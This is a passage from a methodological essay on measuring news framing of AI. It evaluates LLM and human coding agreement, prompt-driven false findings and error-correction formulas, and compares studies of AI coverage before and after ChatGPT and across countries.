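GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, averaged a kappa of 0.52, and a small version of Meta's Llama that runs on a laptop averaged 0.46. DeBERTa did best on the two most common frames, which had the most training examples. Claude was nearly perfect on racial disparities but reached only 0.42 on preparedness, where the coders had also struggled. Naive Bayes missed all ten articles with the global relations frame but still agreed with the researcher on 89 of 100 articles, which again shows why percentage agreement is a poor measure for rare frames. With only nine or ten positive articles, though, changing a couple of labels would change any of these kappas considerably.

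Kunjar and colleagues conclude that human coders consistently outperformed the models. For frame detection, that conclusion depends on which human figure one uses. The coders' agreement was 0.57 when they worked independently and rose to 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements and recoded the disputed articles. By Krippendorff's standard, the independent figure is the right one to use, and Claude did better than that on average and on five of the seven frames. The discussion helped the two coders settle what they meant by each frame, but they would have had to code 100 fresh articles to find out whether it also made the codebook clearer.

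Some of the frames also combine opposing views. The sexual stigma frame covers both writers who warn against stigma and writers who pass moral judgement on gay men, and the global relations frame covers both calls for international cooperation and calls to put the nation first. Two articles with the same label can therefore disagree about the cause and the remedy, so these categories are closer to topics than to frames in Entman's sense. Agreement on them probably overstates how well a model would separate, for example, the cheating lead from the old-question lead.

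The researchers also tried to improve the small Llama model. They had another copy of it judge the answers, gave it written feedback on 30 articles, split the codebook into 55 yes-or-no questions, and asked for confidence scores instead of a verdict. None of this helped much. They advise starting with 50 to 100 hand-coded articles and relying on a single model for a frame only if the coders' first-round kappa is above 0.6. Above that level, they recommend trained classifiers for frames in more than 30 per cent of articles and prompted models for rarer ones. For harder frames they suggest combining several models, or models with human coders, and warn that agreement may still be only moderate. The cut-offs come from a single news story, so they are only starting points for other analysts.

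### Machine-made codebooks

Kunjar and colleagues also tested whether a computer could draw up the list of frames. They ran a topic model on the 2,224 articles their filter had kept, and by their reading its groups overlapped with four of the seven frames. One group had the keywords "gay", "sex", "aids", "men", "hiv" and "stigma". These words show what the articles are about, but not whether their writers opposed the stigma or added to it. Another group consisted largely of words like "his", "my", "he" and "her". Someone would have to read the articles in each group to turn either list into a frame.

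The small Llama model seemed to do better. From 100 articles it produced 213 labels, which the researchers had it merge into 21 themes and then into 11 frames, each with a name, a description and Entman's four elements. The researchers matched these frames to five of their own seven, but found no match for human interest or broader health issues. The model also used the same quotation, about the small share of patients who became very unwell, as its example for both "Global Health Cooperation" and "Neurological Complications", although the quotation has nothing to do with cooperation between countries.

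To test whether the similar-looking frames were interchangeable, the researchers had Llama code the same articles twice, once with each codebook. The two sets of labels agreed with an average kappa of only 0.39, and 0.18 for preparedness. Frames with nearly the same name can apply to different articles, so this test is useful for any machine-made codebook. For the same reason, an analyst shouldn't use a model's list of frames without reading the articles under each label.

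### Newer tests

Newer models have superseded all the ones in the Mpox study, so 0.63 is not an upper limit on what computers can do. Two studies from 2026 add evidence on other subjects, but neither tested the strongest models now available.

Sobhy (2026), in *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, had three open models from OpenAI, Google and Meta label 10,000 French headlines for framing devices such as loaded vocabulary, blame and threat, and took the majority answer. Two people then coded 499 headlines without seeing the models' answers. The models found 86 per cent of the headlines that the people marked for threat, but the people marked only 42 per cent of the headlines that the models did. A study that used the models' labels directly would report about twice as much threat as human coders would.

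Majority voting did not prevent this. On threat and loaded vocabulary, the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so they probably made the same mistakes. Using two models, as Piper and Pearman did, can show that a result depends on the choice of model, but agreement between the models doesn't show that either is right.

Sobhy then trained a classifier on the machine labels and applied it to 902,111 headlines. The classifier gives each headline a score between 0 and 1, and the analyst sets the cut-off that the score must reach for the headline to count. Raising the cut-off for threat to 0.84 brought precision to 0.72. This figure measures agreement with the language models' labels, not with the human coders. A stricter cut-off can remove errors that the classifier adds, but it can't be relied on to remove those it learned from the labels. Sobhy therefore treats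 the final rates as upper bounds.

Such over-counting may be partly because prompts often lack an answer for cases the text doesn't settle. In the Mpox study, the instructions told models to choose yes or no even when uncertain. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) deals with this problem in text annotation generally, where a model must either abstain or make an unsupported inference if an article doesn't mention something. Many articles about AI will recommend no remedy, so a codebook for AI news should offer "not stated" as an answer.

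In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) used a small Llama model to choose the main frame of American immigration news articles from a fixed list of 14. They compared a zero-shot prompt, one with five examples, and a structured one that asked the model to summarise the article, name at least two possible frames and compare them before choosing.

| Prompt | Agreement, equal numbers of each frame | F1, equal numbers | Agreement, natural mix of frames |
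|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 28% | 0.19 | 40% |
| Five examples | 28% | 0.24 | 41% |
| Structured reasoning | 36% | 0.28 | 42% |

Random guessing would give about 7 per cent on the balanced set, so the model did better than chance. The structured prompt helped there, but its advantage shrank to two percentage points on the natural mix, which is what an analyst of real coverage would have. Many of the errors were confusions between similar categories. For example, the model put 17 of 50 articles labelled "policy prescription and evaluation" under "political".

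These errors may be due as much to the task as to the model. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues asked ten people to choose the main frame of ten of the articles. As a group, they chose three to six different frames for each article, and for one article nobody chose the frame that the dataset labeled as correct. Asking for every frame in an article, as the Mpox study did, avoids forcing a choice between two readings that may both be reasonable.

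The ten people then read the model's reasoning and rated how much sense it made. The researchers report an average of 4.1 out of 5, although the mean of the ten articles' averages is about 3.9. Some people who had chosen a different frame were willing to switch after reading the reasoning. On one article, the three people who disagreed with the model rated their willingness to change at 4.3 out of 5, and on another the rating was 1.3. A plausible explanation can evidently sway a coder, so people coding a test set should finish before they see the model's answers.

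### When the choice of model changes the finding

A kappa or F1 score describes how well a model codes single articles, but most framing studies report comparisons. Suppose an analyst has 200 tabloid and 200 broadsheet articles and asks a model whether each presents AI as a threat. With one wording of the question, the model answers yes for 30 per cent of the tabloid articles and 21 per cent of the broadsheet ones. With another wording it answers yes for 18 and 14 per cent. By the usual test, the first difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so large, and the second is not. An analyst who tried only one wording would have no idea that the finding depended on it. (These figures are invented.)

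Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 coding tasks from 21 published datasets with human labels, including several on frames, and had 18 models code the texts with five to seven prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 comparisons between two groups of texts, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

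On average, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time and the smallest about 50 per cent. On frame classification, some models did so more than 65 per cent of the time. These errors occurred without any intent to cheat, but someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94 per cent of cases, and in 70 per cent when only the seven best models were used.

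Accurate coding did not guarantee a correct conclusion. In one task, a model with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. As with human coders, errors that are more common in one of the groups being compared can create a false difference between them, for instance if a model tends to read the sensational wording of tabloids as a threat. High agreement between human coders did not predict correct conclusions either.

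No style of prompt reliably reduced errors. Whether a prompt was long or short, or included examples, accounted for less than 1 per cent of what Baumann and colleagues could explain about the errors. Rewording a prompt could still change the result of a close comparison. Results near the conventional threshold of p = 0.05 were the least reliable, with error rates close to 70 per cent.

The 31 per cent counts a conclusion as wrong even when the two estimates hardly differ, for example when the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model labels give p = 0.06. Conclusions drawn at random would have been wrong about 62 per cent of the time on the same measure. Larger models made fewer errors, although the gains shrank with size. The best model in the study, GPT-4o, is now well out of date, so a current model may well do better, but an analyst can find out only by testing it on the articles in question.

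### Fixing the prompt in advance

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and statistical tests before the analysis and report every combination they tried. Registration works less well here than in a survey because a researcher can first try the prompts on an existing model without disclosing it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes running the registered analysis on a model that has not yet been released. The researcher settles the prompt on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and then uses the first qualifying model released afterwards.

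Researchers tested whether set-ups that produced a false result on one model would do so again on the next one released. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were machine-written. In the other, models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and said on which day they had eaten fewer calories. The right answer was the second day about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, about 73 per cent of the set-ups that produced a false result on one model failed to reproduce it on the next. In the test after registration, six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false result on the previous model failed to do so on the new one.

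However, a small difference was enough to count as a false result. In the diary task, with a sample of 100 pairs, a model only had to choose the second day 53 per cent of the time instead of 50. Some of those results were probably due to chance and wouldn't be expected to carry over anyway. The procedure also guards only against choosing a prompt because of the result it gives. A new model with a registered prompt can still over-count threats, so the analyst has to check it against human coding like any other.

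### Checking and correcting the numbers

To check the model's coding, people code a random sample of the same articles the model will code. The analyst should draw this sample after settling the prompt, because a prompt adjusted to fit a sample will be more accurate on that sample than on other articles. Suppose two people have coded 400 randomly chosen AI articles for a threat frame and resolved their disagreements, and a model has coded the same 400.

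| | People: frame present | People: frame absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 51 | 51 | 102 |
| Model: no | 9 | 289 | 298 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The model found 51 of the 60 articles with the frame, a recall of 0.85. It also wrongly marked 51 of the 340 without it, a false positive rate of 0.15. Now suppose it marks 26 per cent of the 10,000 articles in the rest of the corpus. That 26 per cent mixes correct and false detections:

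measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The corrected share is (0.26 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.11 / 0.70, or about 16 per cent. The uncorrected 26 per cent overstates the frame's share by ten percentage points, even though the model and the human coders agreed on 85 per cent of the sample.

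*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, recall minus the false positive rate, is small. If recall were 0.60 and the false positive rate 0.40, the denominator would be 0.20, and each one-point error in the measured share would shift the corrected share by five points. Even in the better case above, recall and the false positive rate are estimates from 400 articles, and a rough calculation gives the corrected 16 per cent a margin of error of about five points either way.

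The hand-coded sample alone gives 60 of 400, or 15 per cent, with a margin of about 3.5 points. This is more precise than the corrected figure from 10,000 articles, so an analyst who needed only one overall percentage could have stopped after the hand coding. A second estimator in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, known as PPI++, makes better use of the hand coding and the model's labels together. It starts from the hand-coded share and adds a fraction of the difference between the model's rate in the full corpus (26 per cent) and in the sample (25.5 per cent). With a fraction of about 0.45, which suits these numbers, the estimate is 15.2 per cent and the margin falls to about 2.9 points, a smaller improvement than the number of model labels suggests.

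Baumann and colleagues found something similar for comparisons between groups. With 100 hand-coded texts and no model, they found a false difference in about 10 per cent of cases. When they combined hand-coded labels with uncorrected model labels, the rate was 30 to 40 per cent. Two more elaborate corrections also reduced false differences, but raised the rate of missed real ones by up to 60 percentage points. An analyst who hand-codes only 100 articles will also miss many modest differences. With 1,000 hand-coded texts, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20 per cent, lower on average than with any method that relied on a model.

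Even a low false positive rate is a problem for rare frames. Suppose 3 per cent of articles warn that AI could wipe out humanity, and a model finds 85 per cent of them but wrongly marks 5 per cent of the rest. It will mark 7.4 per cent of all articles, about two thirds of them wrongly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case from content moderation, where only one item in a thousand is a true case and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half the detections false. The model will mark few articles for a rare frame, so people can read them all. They should also read a sample of the unmarked articles to see what the model missed.

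*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) covers the whole procedure in Python and R, including ways to carry coding errors into later statistics. An analyst comparing two periods also has to hand-code a sample from each, because the model's error rates may change. Suppose the model from the example marks 20 per cent of articles as using the threat frame before ChatGPT's launch and 27 per cent after it. If its error rates are the same in both periods, the corrected shares are about 7 and 17 per cent, so the frame more than doubled. But if the false positive rate rose from 0.15 to 0.22, perhaps because reporters began to use more dramatic language for ordinary product news, the corrected share after the launch is (0.27 − 0.22) / (0.85 − 0.22), or about 8 per cent, and the frame hardly changed.

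## Measuring how AI coverage changed after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, most researchers agreed that news about AI was largely positive and mainly about business, but they disagreed about whether it was becoming more negative. In their review, Ryazanov and colleagues mention some researchers who saw a slight drift towards negative coverage and others, such as Fast and Horvitz, who saw growing optimism after 2010. These findings are the baseline for any claim about what changed.

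### The picture before November 2022

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) coded 399 articles that five American newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. Business and the economy came up in 66 per cent of the articles and were the main topic of 35 per cent. Benefits of AI appeared in 53 per cent and risks in 48 per cent, although writers tended to be more specific about risks, such as misuse and job losses, than about benefits. The number of negative articles grew along with the total, especially in 2018. Ethics came up in 8 per cent of articles in 2017 and 27 per cent in 2018, or roughly 10 and 38 articles.

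Korneeva and Salge, in *Tracing the Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence*, used LIWC, a standard set of word lists, to calculate the shares of positive and negative words in each of 2,543 New York Times articles from 1980 to 2020. The language was mostly positive and changed little.

Both results could be right. Chuan and colleagues report the number of negative articles in each year, not the share. Their sample contains 10 articles from 2014 and 142 from 2018, so if a fifth were negative in both years, the count would rise from 2 to about 28 without any change in tone.

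The measures also differ. Chuan and colleagues' coders judged whole articles, while LIWC counts positive words such as "improve" and "opportunity" and negative words such as "abuse" and "disappoint". A report that a hiring program kept rejecting women might contain hardly any of the listed negative words. Word lists could also make AI news look more positive than it is if they count "intelligence" as a positive word. The difference in outlets probably matters less, since the New York Times supplied about 59 per cent of the articles from which Chuan and colleagues drew their sample. But Korneeva and Salge's long study period can hide a late change, and their early yearly averages are noisy because they had only 412 articles from the first three decades, about 14 a year.

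The apparent growth in coverage also depends on the starting year. Vicsek and colleagues counted AI articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. Coverage peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023, so growth looks larger when measured from 2022 than from 2019. The researchers also found a cautious tone in these newspapers, but they based that finding on 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

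### Six months before and after the launch

Ryazanov and colleagues compared coverage before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, using 49,120 sentences that mention AI from 5,846 articles. They labelled these sentences with "frames" from linguistics rather than Entman's.

These semantic frames come from FrameNet, a database of English word meanings. A semantic frame is a type of situation with a set of roles. The word "warning", for instance, belongs to the Warning frame, which has roles for a speaker and a topic. In a headline about artists warning against AI-generated images, the artists fill the speaker role and the use of such images fills the topic role. Linguists call these roles "frame elements", but they are unrelated to Entman's four elements. A Warning label shows that somebody warns about something, but not what the article presents as the cause or the remedy.

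A program called LOME assigned 420,155 such labels. Ryazanov and colleagues' procedure would miss much of the two leads about the sixty students. Both leads use "blamed", with the chatbot as the accused in one and lecturers in the other, but the procedure would skip those sentences because neither contains "AI" or "ChatGPT".

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
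| Mentions of AI per article | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related semantic frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related frames, as a share of all semantic frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Statement frames, as a share of all semantic frames | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Leadership frames, as a share of all semantic frames | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Sentences with AI in a human-like role | 190 (3.2%) | 1,011 (2.3%) |

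The monthly number of articles rose by a factor of 6.4. The paper's abstract says media attention rose "tenfold", but the figures in the body don't support that.

Ryazanov and colleagues selected 19 semantic frames related to danger, including weapons, theft and fear. Two of them account for about four fifths of the rise in the frames' combined share. The share for the Warning frame tripled, and the share for Risky_situation, which covers words like "risk" and "harm", nearly doubled. The shares for attacks, weapons and catastrophes hardly moved. Journalists were mostly reporting more warnings and more talk of risk, and some of that change may have come from the scientists and executives who issued the warnings.

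The share of articles containing a danger word rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, partly because articles said more about AI. The average article contained about 7.5 sentences on AI before the launch and 8.6 after it, so later articles had more chances to include such a word. By a rough calculation, the extra sentences alone could have raised the figure to about 42 per cent. Danger's share of all semantic frames, which is not affected by article length in this way, rose by a quarter. Ryazanov and colleagues' significance tests treat every label as independent, although one article can supply dozens, so their very small p-values overstate the certainty.

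Two people then read 400 sentences with danger-related frames, 200 from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. In the remaining sentences, AI protected people against a danger, or the risk was unclear or balanced by benefits. The coders agreed on more than 75 per cent of the sentences. That figure doesn't correct for chance, but both coders found a rise of at least 29 points, which is hard to attribute to inconsistent coding. The rise is also better evidence of a change in framing than the word counts are, because it reflects the role the sentences give AI. Much of the rise came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraud, and about vague threats. The share about vague threats roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent for one coder and from 16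 to 30.5 per cent for the other.

Statement frames, which cover people saying things, became 38 per cent more common relative to all semantic frames, and Leadership frames became 72 per cent more common. Ryazanov and colleagues conclude from this that the discussion increasingly centred on experts and political leaders. But the speaker in a Statement frame can be a newspaper or a chatbot, and a Leadership frame can refer to a chief executive as well as a political leader. The researchers read 50 examples of each frame and didn't count who was speaking. Their results show more quotation and more mentions of people in charge, but not how many of those people were scientists or politicians.

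Ryazanov and colleagues also counted sentences that give AI a human-like role such as thinker or speaker, as in "AI thinks" or "the AI wrote". After ChatGPT's launch, such sentences made up a smaller share of the total but were more than five times as numerous, so someone reading the news in general would have seen them far more often. About 1.9 per cent of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, both before and after the launch, but the number of these articles rose from 15 to 100.

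Much of the fall in the share of human-like descriptions comes from one cliché. In the summer of 2022, news sites ran many stories about what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. The two coders put 42 and 48 of the 190 earlier sentences in this group, but only 11 and 17 of the 200 later ones. Without the cliché, the share falls only from about 2.5 to 2.2 per cent, so the cliché explains roughly two thirds of the decline. The search also counted only phrases built on the word "AI", which excluded "ChatGPT said", although ChatGPT often appeared as the speaker. Human-like descriptions of AI products may therefore have increased even as a share.

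### The headline anxiety index

*An Alien in the Newsroom* covers almost exactly the same twelve months, with headlines from five national and five regional newspapers in Britain, Spain, France, Germany and the United States. The number of AI headlines grew by a factor of 5.16, from 273 to 1,409. Positive sentiment fell by 26 per cent and negative sentiment rose by 59 per cent, though positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

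The researchers distrusted simple sentiment scores, so they built an index of "AI anxiety", meaning unease that comes from presenting AI as an autonomous and opaque force. They scored each headline on nine features. These include whether AI is the grammatical subject, whether it performs a human action, and whether the headline mentions a negative scenario such as AI escaping control. Pronouns, question marks, simple wording, references to the future or to uncertainty, and a lack of named people and places also count towards anxiety. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which condenses overlapping measures into a few combined scores, to reduce the nine features to three components. They added these together and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10.

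The index rose by 10.6 per cent overall. It rose by 61.4 per cent in the regional papers and fell by 6.8 per cent in the national ones. Regional papers started lower and overtook the national ones in February 2023, but both groups' scores began to fall in March.

The index probably doesn't measure anxiety alone. A hypothetical headline such as "Will AI help you plan your next holiday?" would score on several features without alarming anyone. McDonald's omega, which estimates how well a set of items measures one thing, was 0.587 even after the researchers dropped five features to raise it, below the commonly used minimum of 0.7.

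A change in the mix of newspapers also inflates the regional increase. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish regional paper, had the lowest anxiety score of the ten papers. The published growth rates imply that it supplied roughly three quarters of the regional headlines before the launch but only a third afterwards. The other regional papers scored higher, so the regional average would have risen even if no paper had changed its style. The increases at four of the five regional papers were all below the group's 61 per cent, at 16 per cent for the Manchester Evening News, 19 per cent for the Münchner Merkur, 50 per cent for the San Francisco Chronicle and 59 per cent for La Voz. The fifth, Ouest France, had too few headlines to change the average much. Regional papers probably did use more of these features after the launch, but by less than 61 per cent.

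### Coverage after the first six months

Studies of later coverage offer little evidence that it kept getting more negative. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023. Attention rose and then gradually declined, while overall tone stayed level, although the researchers had expected alarm to grow as it had with earlier technologies. The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell, and the share of neutral ones rose.

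Dubèl and colleagues compared each outlet's monthly score with its own average, so the trend is less likely to come from a change in the mix of outlets. A language model classified the sentences, and its labels agreed well with a human coder's on a sample of 100 (an alpha of 0.78). But all the articles they studied were published after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage could have turned more negative at the launch and then levelled off, which would fit both their results and those of Ryazanov and colleagues.

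Sun, Ünlü and Johri (2025), in *The Narrative Construction of Generative AI Efficacy by the Media*, studied 198 articles about ChatGPT in American higher education from November 2022 to October 2024. They found generally positive coverage of teaching and the curriculum, and more negative coverage of entry-level jobs and college admissions. They trained and tested their classifier on 30 hand-labelled articles, holding back 30 per cent for testing, so its reported accuracy of 88.89 per cent means it classified eight of nine articles correctly. The only labels were positive and negative, so there was no suitable label for a balanced article.

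*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, the most recent coverage in any of these studies. The number of headlines peaked in October 2024 and January 2025 and declined towards the middle of 2025. Positive headlines made up 18.3 per cent and negative ones 5.1 per cent, which leaves about three quarters neutral. The researchers see an optimistic bias, but two of the five main themes are stocks and market growth. A rise in Nvidia's share price is good news for investors but may not show that AI is good for anyone else.

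These results are not comparable enough to show a single trend from alarm in 2023 to cheerfulness in 2025. Ryazanov and colleagues judged selected sentences about danger on general news sites, while the preprint measures the tone of headlines in a corpus with a lot of financial news. Showing such a trend would require applying one codebook to the same outlets every year. *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) covers English and Spanish news from 2019 to 2024 and describes a shift in attention from big data to AI and generative tools, so a search only for "AI" would miss part of the earlier discussion.

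### Why before and after is not cause and effect

Ryazanov and colleagues consider the growth in coverage almost certainly due to ChatGPT, although they say that they don't establish causality. For volume this is reasonable, since so many of the later articles mention the chatbot. But the growth didn't all come at launch. Columbia Journalism Review found that online coverage of ChatGPT only really picked up in January and February 2023, around the time BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT, Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine and Google announced its rival, Bard.

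Whether these events count as rival explanations depends on the question. Google's announcement was largely a response to ChatGPT, so its effect on the news is part of the launch's total effect. To show that ChatGPT itself frightened journalists, researchers would have to separate out the effect of Google's announcement.

An existing trend can also look like an effect of the launch. If the share of AI articles with a threat frame were 20 per cent in June 2022 and rose by one point a month until May 2023, it would average 22.5 per cent in the six months before the launch and 28.5 per cent in the six months after. A before-and-after comparison would show a rise of six points even though the trend did not change when ChatGPT appeared. Such a trend is quite possible, because image generators were already in the news before the launch.

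To separate a trend from a break, analysts can use an interrupted time series:

share in month t = a + b × t + c × after + d × (months since launch) + error

Here "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on, and "months since launch" stays at 0 until the launch. b is the trend before the launch, c is the jump at launch, and d is the change in the trend afterward. In the example above, b is 1 and both c and d are 0. Six months of data from before the launch are too few to estimate b well, so an analyst would want at least two years, with enough articles in each month.

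A time series alone can't rule out that something else in the same weeks caused the change. For that, the analyst needs a comparison group, such as coverage of another technology in the same outlets. If the threat frame rose from 12 to 22 per cent in AI news and from 10 to 14 per cent in the comparison news, the estimated effect would be 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points. This assumes that the frame would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both, which data from earlier months can help to check. Cryptocurrency would be a bad choice because the exchange FTX collapsed in the month ChatGPT launched, which would have made that coverage more negative. Articles that mention AI only in passing, like those Piper and Pearman used for comparison, would also be a poor control, since ChatGPT may have changed them too.

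Studying several events also helps. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis (Paluch, 2026), examines tone around a series of GPT releases. A shift in tone after each major release, but not after randomly chosen dates, would be much stronger evidence of an effect than a single shift.

Comparisons that run into 2025 have a newer problem, because language models now write some of the news. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tracks ten veteran reporters. The share of their articles that a detector flagged as wholly or partly machine-written rose from zero before ChatGPT to 16 per cent in 2023 and 40 per cent in 2025. The researchers picked these ten because their recent work already contained such text, so they aren't typical. But *Echoes of Automation* (2025), which covers more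 than 40,000 articles, also reports a tenfold rise in fully machine-written articles at local news agencies, with major agencies the least affected. Detectors make mistakes, and some of the flagged items were apparently weather forecasts and other templates. Even so, if chatbots use certain words more often than journalists do, a word-based measure could show a change in journalists' views of AI when only their writing tools had changed. Coding the problem, cause, judgement and remedy by hand is less prone to this error.

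### Where the corpora end

| Study | Period of the articles |
|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | January 2009 to September 2018 |
| Korneeva and Salge | 1980 to 2020 |
| Vicsek and colleagues, coded articles | July 2021 to June 2022 |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 |
| *An Alien in the Newsroom* | 1 June 2022 to 31 May 2023 |
| Dubèl and colleagues | January to October 2023 |
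| Piper and Pearman | January 2022 to September 2024 |
| Sun and colleagues | November 2022 to October 2024 |
| Paganoni and Becerra | 2019 to 2024 |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | August 2024 to July 2025 |

The two studies that compare the months before and after ChatGPT's launch end one day after hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. They cover the release of GPT-4 but almost none of the reaction to that statement. They also miss the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, as does the study by Dubèl and colleagues. The corpora that end in 2024 miss the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, which upset stock markets in January 2025. The preprint's headlines end just before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and none of the corpora in the table contains an article from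 2026.

A study can be published long after the news coverage it analyzes. Vicsek and colleagues' article came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last news story they coded. Someone who cites Ryazanov and colleagues for the claim that the media "now" present AI as a danger is citing evidence from the spring of 2023.

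## Comparing AI coverage across countries and outlets

Articles from two countries, like articles from two periods, can differ for reasons unrelated to the country or period. In *Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence*, one of the broadest comparisons of AI news, Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) ran a topic model on 38,787 articles published in 12 countries between 2010 and 2023 and interpreted the resulting groups as nine frames. They found North American news more negative than news from other regions, according to Piper and Pearman.

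The groups that a topic model produces may be topics rather than frames, so two countries can differ on them only because their journalists cover different subjects. Pooling fourteen years of news can also make regions look different when they treat AI the same way. Suppose newspapers in the Global North and the Global South (roughly, richer and poorer countries) both used a threat frame in 10 per cent of articles in every year before ChatGPT and 30 per cent after it. If half of the northern articles and four fifths of the southern ones appeared after the launch, the threat frame would appear in 20 per cent of all northern articles and 26 per cent of all southern ones. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the regions year by year.

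Bárbara Mota used topic modelling and sentiment analysis to compare 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in six newspapers from the North and six from the South. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026), Mota concluded that the two regions are at different stages of taking up AI and that their newspapers therefore tell fundamentally different stories about it. Southern newspapers place more hope in AI, especially as a way to catch up and depend less on foreign technology. Coverage of AI and politics more than sextupled in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, so a comparison that stops in 2022 could produce quite different results from one that runs to 2024.

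### Story morals in four regions

Piper and Pearman compared newspapers from North America, China, India and the Middle East by having two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, each state the moral of every article in one sentence. The models then reduced that sentence to at most three keywords. The researchers chose one of eight versions of the prompt at random for each article, so that the results would not depend on a single wording.

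In North American articles about AI, keywords such as "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias" were unusually common, and "progress", "prosperity" and "collaboration" were unusually rare. Piper and Pearman then sorted some of the keywords into a caution group of 13 words, including "risk", "ethics", "fairness", "responsibility" and "trust", and an innovation group of ten, including "progress", "efficiency" and "adaptation".

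These groups differ greatly from Entman's frame elements. A model might reduce the cheating lead to "honesty" and "integrity", which belong to neither group. It might reduce the old-question lead to "adaptation" and "responsibility", so the article would count as both cautionary and innovative. A story about a bank that won its customers' trust with an accurate chatbot could count as cautionary because of the word "trust".

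Pairs of people checked the keywords by rating their relevance to 100 AI articles. They judged 96 per cent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 per cent of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant. But a reader might have chosen a different keyword even when the model's was relevant, and the raters did not write morals of their own.

The two models also differed from each other. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, Gemini assigned a cautionary keyword to about 67 per cent of North American AI articles and GPT-4o to about 49 per cent, a difference nearly as large as the one between North American and Chinese newspapers. The share of cautionary articles therefore means little by itself. The comparison between regions is more reliable, because both models read the same articles and both found more caution in North America.

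### Bad news about everything

Journalists generally give failures, conflicts and losses more space than things that go well, and some newspapers do this more than others. Piper and Pearman's comparison set, drawn from the articles their filter rejected, helps distinguish this habit from negativity specific to AI.

The table gives the estimated share of articles with a negative portrayal. Figures marked "about" are rough calculations from the published coefficients.

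| Region | AI articles | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China | 12.8% | 24.5% |
| Middle East | 14.7% | about 22% |
| India | about 14% | 14.9% |

North American newspapers are the most negative in both columns, and they are more negative in the comparison articles than in their AI coverage. If their journalists had a particular worry about AI, the gap between North America and the other regions should be wider for AI articles than for the comparison articles. The gap with India is narrower for AI articles (about 19 points against 26), and the gap with the Middle East is about the same in both columns. A researcher who saw only the first column would conclude that North American journalists are more than twice as likely as others to portray AI negatively, and might look for reasons in American attitudes to technology.

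China is a partial exception. Its gap with North America is about 20 points for AI articles and 16 for the comparison articles, because the Chinese outlets were only half as likely to be negative in AI articles as in the comparison articles. Some of the apparent North American caution about AI may therefore reflect Chinese enthusiasm. One of the two Chinese outlets, China Daily, is state-owned, and the Chinese government promotes AI as a national priority.

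The models assessed how AI was portrayed even in the comparison articles, so the 40.8 per cent is a poor measure of how negative North American news is in general, although it probably reflects some of that negativity.

The mix of subjects also affects how positive a region's coverage is. In North American articles about AI, portrayals were most negative in stories about politics, and also tended to be negative in those about media, entertainment and law. They were generally more positive in stories about healthcare, semiconductors, retail and finance. A region whose newspapers run more business news would therefore have more positive AI coverage overall, even if its journalists treated each industry as North American journalists do. Comparing the regions industry by industry would show how much of the gap comes from the mix of subjects.

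### What the adjustment removes

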